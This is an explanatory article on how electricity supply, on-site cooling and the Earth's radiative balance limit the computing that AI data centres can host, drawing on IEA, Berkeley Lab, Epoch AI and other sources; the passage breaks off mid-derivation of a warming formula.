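# Waste heat and energy supply as limits on how much computing the Earth can host

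## Power, heat and the Earth's energy balance

Energy supply and waste heat both limit how much computing a planet can host. A computer needs a steady supply of electric power and turns nearly all of it into heat, which has to leave the chip, then the building, and eventually the planet. Neither limit has mattered much on a global scale so far, because computers use only a few percent of the world's electricity, but the rapid construction of data centres for artificial intelligence has made both a practical concern. The same calculations apply to data centres on today's grids, an Earth run on reactors or solar panels, satellites that carry computers, and hypothetical collectors all around the Sun. Investment can change the limits set by grids, factories and launch prices, but not those set by physics.

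### Energy, power and how statisticians count them

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and a petawatt is a thousand trillion. Published statistics mostly give yearly totals of energy, usually in terawatt-hours (TWh) for electricity and exajoules (EJ) for fuels. One gigawatt sustained for a year delivers 8.76 TWh, and one terawatt sustained for a year delivers about 31.6 EJ.

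Primary energy is energy as people take it from fuel, sunlight or wind, before any conversion losses. Coal and nuclear plants produce heat and turn part of it into electricity. Thermodynamics limits that share to 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). With steam at 560 K and cooling water at 300 K, the limit is 46%. Working reactors convert about a third, so one watt of nuclear electricity requires about three watts of primary energy. Wind turbines and solar panels generate electricity without making heat first. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a yearly compilation from a British professional body, counts them by the electricity they produce but counts reactors by the heat they need. A country that replaces coal power with solar therefore lowers its primary energy use even if it uses just as much electricity.

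On that count the world used just over 600 EJ in 2025, an average of 19 TW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the total at 655 EJ, or 20.8 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Much of the gap is probably firewood and other solid biomass, which the IEA includes. A rounded figure of 20 TW is accurate enough for everything that follows. The total is growing slowly. It rose by 1.3% in 2025, or about a quarter of a terawatt, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

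Electricity makes up about a sixth of this. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026). The Energy Institute's figure of 32,202 TWh, or 3.7 TW, is for gross generation, which includes the electricity used by power stations themselves and lost in power lines.

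Published estimates of how much electricity data centres use differ widely. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, an average draw of about 55 GW. The Energy Institute gives 788 TWh, about 90 GW, from the data company S&P Global, even though S&P's count leaves out small server rooms. S&P builds its estimate from a database of sites, with assumptions about how heavily the machines are used and how much power goes to cooling. Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so the true figure could be near either estimate. On both estimates, data centres use around 2% of the world's electricity, and that electricity equals less than half a percent of the world's primary energy.

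### Why a computer's power ends as heat

Energy does not disappear, so whatever energy flows into a machine must either stay there or come out. An electric crane leaves part of its energy in the raised load. A computer stores almost no energy, because a full memory holds hardly more than an empty one, and the results of its calculations carry away a negligible amount.

A chip turns electricity into heat in a few places, which Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) trace in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the silicon technology behind practically all present processors. Its transistors are tiny switches, and the chip represents a 0 or a 1 by whether electric charge is present. To change a value, the circuit charges a transistor or lets the charge drain away, and in ordinary designs nearly all the energy stored in that charge turns into heat as it drains. The wires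 between transistors need charging and discharging in the same way. They have come to dominate energy use as transistors have shrunk, because the charge a given length of wire must hold has barely changed. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collect, sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), four times as much as an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. A little current also leaks through transistors that are switched off.

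Energy that leaves a data centre in other forms, such as light in optical fibres or air pushed out by fans, becomes heat elsewhere moments later. For cooling purposes, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts produces 100 megawatts of heat.

The same holds for nearly everything else that people do with energy. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that "all the energy used by man is transformed into heat", and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) takes this passage as its starting point. Energy statistics can obscure this. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the head of the think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, but this counts only the energy lost before it does anything useful. The remaining third mostly becomes heat too, for example when walls absorb lamplight or brakes stop a car.

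The source of the energy does matter for the planet. Coal and uranium would otherwise have stored their energy for ages, so using them adds heat to the Earth's surface and air. The energy in wind, falling water and sunlight was going to become heat anyway, and a turbine or a solar panel mostly changes where and when that happens. Solar panels are a partial exception, since a dark panel absorbs some light that paler ground would have reflected.

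### Sunlight in, infrared out

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface directly facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to Columbia University's *Solar Radiation & The Earth's Energy Balance*. The Earth intercepts sunlight over the area of a disc, but its spherical surface has four times that area, so the average over day and night and all latitudes is 340 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that comes to about 173,000 TW.

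By NASA's figures, clouds, ice, bright ground and the air reflect 29% of incoming sunlight, while the atmosphere absorbs 23% and the surface 48%. The reflected fraction is the planet's albedo. The absorbed sunlight averages about 240 watts per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or roughly 120,000 TW over the whole globe. It drives the weather and nearly all life, and it far exceeds human energy use.

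| Flow | Terawatts | Watts per square metre of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 173,000 | 340 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 120,000 | about 240 |
| Human primary energy, 2025 | about 20 | 0.04 |
| Electricity consumption, 2025 | 3.3 | 0.006 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 to 0.09 | 0.0001 to 0.0002 |

To keep a steady temperature, the Earth must lose heat as fast as it gains it. It sits in a vacuum, with no air or water outside to carry heat off, so its only outlet is radiation. Every warm body gives off radiation, and at ordinary temperatures nearly all of it is infrared. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

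power per square metre = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The formula describes an ideal emitter. Real surfaces emit a fraction of that amount, called the emissivity. An ideal surface at 300 K (27 °C) sheds about 460 watts per square metre from each exposed face. At 600 K it sheds sixteen times as much, over 7,000 watts. Because of the fourth power, a hot radiator can be much smaller than a cool one and shed the same heat. The fourth power also keeps the climate from running away under modest changes, because a slightly warmer planet sheds noticeably more heat.

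If the Earth radiated straight to space like an ideal emitter, 240 watts per square metre would correspond to 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface in fact averages about 288 K, or 15 °C, and at that temperature it emits some 390 watts per square metre. The atmosphere accounts for the difference: it absorbs most of the infrared from below and sends part of it back down, which is the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam write the whole balance in one line:

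S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, A is the albedo (about 0.3), and T is the surface temperature. The factor τ is the net share of the surface's infrared that escapes to space, which must be about 0.6 for the two sides to match for the present Earth. Q is the heat that technology adds, averaged over the globe. If Q rises, the left side exceeds the right, and the surface warms until its radiation restores the balance. The equation treats the planet as a single point with a fixed atmosphere and ignores the heat carried by rising air. It is useful for estimating orders of magnitude and seeing which quantities matter, but more detailed results require climate models.

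Today Q is only 0.04 watts per square metre, or twenty terawatts spread over the Earth's whole surface. That is about half of what radioactive decay inside the Earth supplies and one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. The greenhouse gases that people have added since industrialisation trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much as Q. Present global warming therefore comes from greenhouse gases, and waste heat would start to matter only if energy use grew many times over.

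### Three separate limits

Discussions of computing and energy often run together three limits that behave quite differently.

Power supply is the rate at which generators, fuel, solar panels and power lines can deliver electricity to computers. At present it depends on how fast people can build power stations and grid connections, and in the long run on how much sunlight or nuclear fuel is available.

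On-site heat removal means carrying heat from the chips to the surrounding air or water before the chips get too hot. It is hard because the heat is concentrated. The IEA expects a single rack of AI servers, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, to give off as much heat as 30 household gas boilers within a few years. The power density of such servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Adding pumps, pipes and cooling towers eases the problem, as does spreading the same machines over more ground.

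The Earth as a whole can shed heat only by emitting infrared radiation to space. Cooling equipment just moves heat from one place to another, and the electricity it uses adds a little more. Spreading the machines out does not reduce the total either. How much added heat the Earth can take depends on how many degrees of warming people will accept, so any waste-heat ceiling should be given with the warming it assumes.

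A data centre's location and power supply can make it easy to cool but a large source of heat for the planet, or the reverse. One powered by a reactor beside a cold sea is easy to cool, yet each watt of electricity it uses adds about three watts of heat to the Earth, including about two that the reactor releases while generating it. A solar-powered site in a hot desert is harder to cool but adds far less new heat to the climate. A satellite has no air or river to carry its heat away and must radiate all of it from its own surfaces, but it has little effect on the Earth's energy balance.

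### From watts to operations

So far a watt has been a watt, whatever the machine does with it. To turn power into computing takes one more quantity, computing efficiency, the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Because a watt is a joule per second,

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

This is true by the definition of the units. The hard part is determining the efficiency, starting with what to count as an operation. The usual unit in AI is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format with a fixed number of bits. With fewer bits, numbers are less precise but each operation uses less energy. AI models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and chip makers have moved from 16 bits to 8 and now to 4 (called FP16, FP8 and FP4).

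NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes figures for a complete 100-megawatt site built from its current Vera Rubin systems. The site holds 40,000 processors, or 2.5 kilowatts per processor including its share of everything else on the site. It performs 1.4 × 10²¹ FP4 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. It performs half as many in FP8, and 1.6 × 10¹² per joule in FP16. NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10²¹ FP4 operations per second, but that rate applies only to calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. All of these are peak rates, and real programs reach only part of them.

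The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that it doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a gain of roughly 40% a year. This improvement cannot continue forever with the present kind of chip.

The most general reason is a result that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in 1961. Erasing a bit takes a system that could have been in either of two states and forces it into one. The lost information has to show up as disorder somewhere else, and that means heat in the surroundings. The least possible amount per erased bit is

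E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2; the slip is much smaller than the uncertainties in their estimate.) A colder chip has a lower limit, but on Earth that gains nothing overall. Even an ideal refrigerator, pumping the heat from the cold chip up to room temperature, uses enough energy to cancel the saving exactly.

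Real silicon will stop well short of this. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate where, for conventional processors working on 4-bit numbers. A transistor that has to hold its value reliably against thermal noise needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy or more, and they assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. Control circuits and other overheads add to this, so their range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. They calculate the energy used in the wires by multiplying the number of wires that need charging by their length, their capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage, with lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Leakage was too small to matter in most cases.

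They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and added up the energy each time. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of five in either direction. This figure is best read as a central guess at where progress stops. The voltage and wire lengths are engineering judgements, and the estimate leaves out analogue chips, optical links and designs that compute inside the memory.

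Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency can still improve about 200-fold from NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022. Measured from the Vera Rubin site in FP4, the remaining improvement is about 340-fold, even though the hardware is newer. This is partly because the site figure includes networking and other overheads, and partly because of the conversion between formats. Ho and colleagues assume that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation sixteenfold, while NVIDIA's own figures show a gain of less than ninefold. At 40% a year, a 340-fold improvement would take about 17 years.

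If the world devoted one terawatt to computing, that would be 11 to 18 times the present draw of all data centres and nearly a third of the world's electricity. The Landauer limit applies to erased bits, so comparing computing with it requires assuming a number of erasures per operation. A generous choice is 30, the low end of the range for switches.

| Efficiency | FP4 operations per joule | Operations per second from 1 TW | Power needed for 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations per second |
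|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin site, 2026 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 TW |
| Conventional silicon at its estimated bound | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 3 GW |
| Landauer limit, 30 erased bits per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 1.2 MW |

The amount of computing differs by a factor of nearly a million between the top and bottom rows, but every row requires generating a terawatt of power and removing a terawatt of heat. The bounds on energy per operation thus determine how much computing a given amount of power can support, while power supply and heat removal determine how much power can be used. Better chips would let the same work run on far less power, as the last column shows, but they would not cap total power use, because people can always use the saved power for more computing.

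Reversible computing avoids erasing bits and recovers most of the energy stored in a circuit's transistors instead of losing it as heat. It could in principle perform more computation per unit of energy than the Landauer limit allows for circuits that erase bits. Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require a thorough redesign of today's chips. Any power that reversible machines still drew would end up as heat.

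## Today's AI data centres: finding power and removing heat on site

Companies building AI data centres today run short of deliverable power well before they run short of energy or ways to remove heat. Power lines, transformers and generators take longer to build than the data centres that need them. Removing heat from a site is a more familiar engineering job that requires water, electricity and land.

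### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those devoted mainly to AI used 50% more, according to the IEA. In its central projection, total consumption roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, which would be an average of 108 GW and about 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres triples over the same period in this projection. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, projects a total of 2,354 TWh in 2035.

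The most detailed figures cover the United States and come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Its December 2024 report estimated that data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still used the 2023 estimate as a baseline this January. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) has since updated these numbers. It estimates 192 TWh for 2024 and projects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring this year's total to about 300 TWh. Its main estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the older range. For 2030 it is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

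They arrive at these numbers by counting machines. They start from shipments of servers and AI chips, subtract the servers that have reached the end of their working lives (about five years for AI servers), and multiply the rest by an average power. Then they add storage, networking, cooling and electrical losses. The average power depends on how busy a server is:

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

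For servers that run finished AI models to answer users (inference), Smith and colleagues assume a utilisation of only 20% in 2030, because operators install enough machines for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues set idle power at 20% of the rated maximum. Even if such a server drew its full rated power when busy, it would average 36% of that power, compared with 84% for a server that trains models at 80% utilisation. Good measurements of inference utilisation are not available. Raising both the utilisation and the idle share to 30% increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh, more than any other single change they tested.

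Published figures in gigawatts also look much larger than those in terawatt-hours because gigawatts usually refer to capacity, the largest load a building can serve or its grid connection allows, whereas terawatt-hours reflect average power. Operators keep a reserve for failures and maintenance, and Smith and colleagues assume that average draw is about half the grid connection's capacity. Their 649 TWh for 2030 is an average of 74 GW but requires 148 GW of connections. Similarly, S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 64.4 GW as the grid power supplied to US data centres in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines, while Smith and colleagues' estimates imply an average of about 27 GW that year without the mines.

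AI accounts for a growing share of data-centre electricity use. In Smith and colleagues' main estimate, AI servers use 55% of US data-centre electricity in 2030, excluding their share of the cooling. Epoch AI found about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if growth continues at its recent pace, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of US industry in 2025.

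The other capacity forecast in the table comes from BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

| Forecast for 2030 | What it counts | Average draw | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centres | 108 GW | |
| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres | 74 GW (range 59 to 96) | 148 GW of grid connections |
| Smith and colleagues | US, AI servers without cooling | 41 GW | |
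| BloombergNEF | US, all data centres | | 118 GW installed |
| Ostrovsky | US, AI data centres, if the trend continues | | 100 GW |

The first two rows do not fit together well. Together they imply that the US share of the world's data-centre electricity would rise from about half in 2025 to two-thirds in 2030, with little growth in other countries. More likely the two groups disagree about the United States, for which the IEA projected only about 430 TWh in its 2025 report. Smith and colleagues work from the chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship. They assign all the custom AI chips of companies such as Google and Amazon to US sites, and they do not model shortages of grid power, whereas the IEA allows for bottlenecks. The Berkeley figure is therefore closer to what the chips would use if they all had a grid connection.

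### Why power is scarce when energy is not

A grid has to meet demand in every hour of the year, so engineers size it for the few hours when demand peaks. Outside those hours, energy can be very cheap. On the main Texas grid, maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. In 2020, the price of power at 1 pm was 93% of the price in the day's most expensive hour. By 2025 it was 39%. A data centre that ran only at midday could easily buy energy, but its owner has spent billions on chips and wants to run them at all hours, including windless evenings.

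A developer who wants a large connection first applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of the delay and cost to the assumption in these studies that everything draws power at once. As Mytton points out in *AI's power problem*, grid operators have reason to be cautious because they are responsible for keeping the power on for existing customers. AI sites also put an unusual strain on the grid because, according to the IEA, their load can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

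Applications then wait in a queue. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) put the processing time for US grid connections at about 53 months. *Bypassing the Grid*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, puts the longest waits for data centres at seven years. Many queued projects are speculative. When Ohio Power began to require financial commitments from large customers, its pipeline shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF.

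If the study shows that a line is too small, the operator has to build another, and long transmission lines are among the slowest parts of a power system to add. Mytton gives the example of northern Scotland, where the grid cannot always carry the output of wind farms to customers further south.

The grid may also need more firm capacity, meaning generators that can run whenever operators need them. Gas turbines are the usual choice. Orders for them rose 70% in 2025, and buyers now face backlogs of several years. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks, along with memory chips and advanced chip packaging.

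Data centres themselves take less time to build. According to BloombergNEF, the largest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a US site, including three before construction starts. Other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Both groups therefore build in less than three years, and could save more time on permits, power and planning than on construction.

### Gas on site, solar with batteries, and nuclear contracts

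Many developers plan to generate their own power, mostly from natural gas, instead of waiting for a grid connection. In March 2026 data centres worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas generation running and about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By July BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announced gas capacity for US data centres but could find a target date for only 56% of it. The IEA checked satellite images of the US projects and saw land clearing or construction at about one in five. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

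Burning gas on site can supply a data centre with power very quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Afterwards, concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

Off-grid power is harder to repeat at scale. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, because it has no outside supply when a turbine fails. A one-gigawatt data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or engines, which come from the same overbooked factories that supply the utilities. Under these conditions, the IEA is not convinced that going off-grid saves time for large projects. Projects can also lose political support. More than a third of those that BloombergNEF tracks are in Texas,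 and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the state's governor had announced a pause in data-centre approvals.

Factories can mass-produce solar panels and batteries, and crews can install them quickly. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*, Jigar Shah, who headed the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, calls them the only way to meet the country's growth goals. So far they have supplied very little power on site, which BloombergNEF attributes to the land they occupy and the difficulty of producing power on demand. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists a 300-megawatt solar farm on 2,300 acres in Texas and another in Nevada that will have 500 megawatts on about 3,500 acres. Both work out to around 3 hectares per megawatt. Panels reach their rated capacity only in full sun.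 If they average a quarter of it over the year, a steady gigawatt needs 4 GW of panels, which cover about 120 square kilometres, plus enough batteries to get through the night and some reserve for cloudy weeks. Most present battery systems run down after a few hours, so a mix of solar, batteries and gas is easier to build than solar and batteries alone.

Nuclear contracts are mostly for power in later years. Morgan Lewis notes that large technology companies signed several in 2025, with both operating and retired plants. Buying the output of a running reactor gives a data centre steady power but adds none to the grid, so someone else has to replace that power. Reopening a retired plant adds power, but few such plants exist. New reactors take much longer. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours gas in the near term, expects in *The Rise of AI* that nuclear power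 will meet more of the demand only after 2030.

### Will power hold back AI?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumed in March 2025 that electricity was the tightest constraint on US computing. BloombergNEF has since estimated from forecasts of AI chip sales that the United States would add 207 GW of data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limited construction. It expects energy constraints to keep 63 GW of that from being built. The US grid has connected at most 10 GW of new data-centre demand in any one year. If that rate does not rise, even BloombergNEF's lower forecast requires 48 GW of on-site gas power by 2035.

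In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argue instead that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's overview, also from Epoch AI, sets out much of the economic case. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so operators who can afford the chips can afford to pay extra for power. At 2.5 kilowatts per processor, as at NVIDIA's Vera Rubin site, a year of continuous running uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours. That costs about $2,200 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a processor and its share of the building cost tens of thousands of dollars. Doubling the price of electricity would give an AI company little reason to leave its chips unused.

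Ostrovsky also argues that US power generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, so the lack of growth is a poor guide to how fast the country could build. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) accept Epoch AI's conclusion and add that turbine makers may expand their factories. In the meantime, companies can combine gas, solar and batteries off the grid if they pay a premium.

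Another possibility is to use the existing grid better. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could serve another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of 22 hours of full shutdown. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that a federal advisory board thinks operators could also send some inference work to regions with spare power, but still sees a need for more firm capacity. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be shutting down at peak times if it were easy. Idle chips lose money, and training runs need steady power.

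The price argument is stronger over ten years than over two. A rich company can outbid a utility for a turbine in 2027, but all the buyers together cannot get more turbines than the factories make that year. Under Smith and colleagues' forecast, the United States would have to add 17.4 GW of data-centre connections a year from 2024 to 2030, or about 104 GW in all. At the record rate of 10 GW a year, the grid would add 60 GW. Adding the IEA's 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas, most of it in the United States, would leave a gap of very roughly 20 to 30 GW. But the forecast assumes that data centres use, on average, only half the capacity of their connections. If they used 60%, the total requirement would fall from 148 to about 124 GW, which would close most of the gap without new power lines.

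A shortage of power therefore seems likely to delay part of the US buildout and raise its cost, but not to stop it. Consistent with this, BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data-centre capacity in 2030 by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026. AI chips are also scarce, so extra power would not immediately bring a matching increase in computing. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used in these chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

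### Getting the heat out of a gigawatt campus

A campus that draws one gigawatt has to get rid of one gigawatt of heat. Epoch AI estimates that AI processors use about 40% of a site's power. The rest goes to memory, other processors, network equipment, power conversion and cooling. Smith and colleagues estimate that AI facilities use about 0.145 watts for cooling and electrical losses for each watt that reaches the computing equipment. On a one-gigawatt campus, that is about 127 megawatts.

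Older data centres blow cold air through the servers. This no longer suffices for the densest AI racks, because air can hold so little heat. The heat that a stream of fluid carries away each second is

heat flow = mass per second × specific heat × temperature rise

where specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. To carry off one gigawatt with a temperature rise of 10 °C takes 24 cubic metres of water per second, or about 83,000 cubic metres of air. Newer AI data centres therefore pump a liquid coolant through metal plates that take up heat from the chips. Outside the rack the coolant passes its heat to a separate stream of water, and that water carries it outdoors.

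Data centres release this heat outdoors in two main ways. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes full of warm water. It loses no water, but it cannot cool the water below the temperature of the air. A cooling tower lets the water trickle down through moving air so that some of it evaporates. Evaporating each kilogram takes about 2.4 million joules, most of which comes from the remaining water and so cools it.

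A cooling tower can cool water below the air temperature, but not below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth with air moving past it. The drier the air, the faster water evaporates from the cloth and the lower the reading. The wet-bulb temperature is about 23 °C on a desert afternoon at 40 °C and 20% humidity, but about 32 °C on a tropical day at 35 °C and 80% humidity. Evaporative cooling therefore works best in deserts, where water is often scarce.

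Removing the whole gigawatt by evaporation would use about 410 kilograms of water per second, or 35,000 cubic metres a day. That is 3.4 billion US gallons a year, nearly a third of the 10.9 billion that all of Google used in 2025, a figure quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A real cooling tower needs more, because operators regularly drain some water to keep minerals from building up.

Dry coolers avoid this but use more electricity because their fans move far more air. On hot days the water may still come back too warm for the chips. The site then needs chillers, which are large refrigerators that pump heat from the coolant to the hotter air outside. A chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity would need 200 megawatts to remove one gigawatt of heat, and would need it on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioners are already straining the grid. If the extra electricity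 comes from a steam power plant with its own cooling tower, the water that tower evaporates offsets part of the saving.

Warmer coolant eases the trade-off between water and electricity use. Servers that accept coolant at 45 °C can release their heat to air at 35 °C without a chiller. Liquid cooling makes such temperatures more practical because the cold plates touch the chips directly. However, warmer coolant leaves a smaller margin before the chips overheat, and the coolers must be bigger because heat flows more slowly across a small temperature difference.

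Water is mainly a local problem. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compared the water demand of ten US sites with the capacity of their local water systems and found that demand ranged from 0.2% to 134% of capacity. Where demand exceeds capacity, the developer must find a new source or choose another way of cooling.

### Warming around data centres

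If the gigawatt campus covers 4 square kilometres, its heat averages 250 watts per square metre, about as much as the sunlight that an average square metre of the Earth absorbs. Wind carries most of this heat away from a single site. If the ground could lose the extra heat only by radiating it to space, the site would be more than 50 °C hotter, according to the simple energy balance from the previous section. In a breeze of 3 metres per second that mixes the heat through the lowest 500 metres of air, the air crossing a site 2 kilometres wide would warm by about 0.3 °C. On a calm night, with a wind of 1 metre per second and mixing only up to 100 metres, it would warm by about 4 °C. If an on-site gas plant powers the campus and converts 40% of its fuel energy into electricity, it releases another 1.5 GW of heat next to the campus.

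The most widely reported measurements come from *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), which used satellite readings of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 to track how temperatures changed around more than 6,000 data centres after they began operating. The surrounding land warmed by about 2 °C on average and by as much as 9 °C in some places (Fortune, 2026). The effect reached about 10 kilometres from the sites, an area with up to 343 million people worldwide. According to the blog Green Risks (2026), it fell to 30% of its full strength within 7 kilometres.

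The study does not establish that waste heat caused this warming. The Uptime Institute, an advisory body for the data-centre industry, notes that the study only implies this link. A data centre replaces fields or woods with roofs, roads and car parks. These surfaces absorb sunlight and have little water to evaporate, so they get hot whatever the building contains. New roads, substations and warehouses often follow. Satellite readings averaged over the area include the warming from all of this construction.

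Andy Masley makes this objection and calculates that exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of the average warming, and realistically almost none. Masley thinks the satellites mostly detected hot buildings, while the undeveloped land around them did not change.

The energy figures support Masley on the main point. If the 6,000 sites used all the electricity consumed by the world's data centres in 2025, which was 90 gigawatts on the higher estimate, each would average 15 megawatts. Spread over a circle with a 10-kilometre radius, that is 0.05 watts per square metre. Ground that is 2 °C warmer gives off about 11 watts per square metre more infrared, before counting the heat that the wind removes. The waste heat is therefore more than 200 times too small to warm the whole circle by 2 °C, though it could still have a noticeable effect close to a large site. A future gigawatt campus would release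 about 3 watts per square metre over the same circle, which could have a small effect even at some distance.

Surface temperature also differs from the temperature of the air that people feel, and a dark roof can be far hotter than the air above it. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes the general case against using satellite surface readings to judge the danger of heat in cities. To isolate the waste heat, researchers would need thermometers upwind and downwind of working data centres, on calm nights as well as windy days. They would also need to compare the data centres with warehouses of similar size, built on similar land at about the same time. A warehouse has the same hot roof and car park but uses very little power.

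### What money and time can change

Most of the obstacles at today's scale are temporary. Better rules can clear speculative projects from connection queues within a few years, and data centres that agree to use less power at peak times can connect before the grid has firm capacity for their full load. More turbines and transformers require new factories, which manufacturers will build if they expect the orders to last. Transmission lines take longer to build because they need land and permits across long distances, and paying more does little to speed up a disputed permit. BloombergNEF finds that most of the new policies to speed up connections are too recent to judge.

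Data centre operators can pay to replace water with dry coolers, chillers and electricity, and can buy enough land to spread the heat out. But the outside air temperature, which they can't change, sets the temperature at which a site sheds its heat, and therefore how much equipment and electricity the cooling takes. Wind disperses the heat from a single campus once it leaves the site. With enough campuses, the limit becomes how much heat the whole planet can shed.

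## An Earth run on nuclear power: how much heat the planet can shed

Even if fuel never ran short, waste heat would limit how many data centres the Earth could host. Uranium, hydrogen for fusion reactors and coal all add heat to what sunlight brings, and the Earth has to become warmer to radiate the extra heat away. The limit therefore depends on how many degrees of warming people accept.

### From added heat to degrees

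The energy balance from the opening section gives the warming directly. Without waste heat, the absorbed sunlight S(1 − A)/4 equals τσT₀⁴, where T₀ is the present surface temperature of 288 K. Waste heat Q raises the temperature by ΔT:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσ(T₀ + ΔT)⁴

Dividing this by the balance without waste heat removes both τ and σ:

(1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/[S(1 − A)]

Taking the fourth root gives the exact result of Balbi and Lingam:

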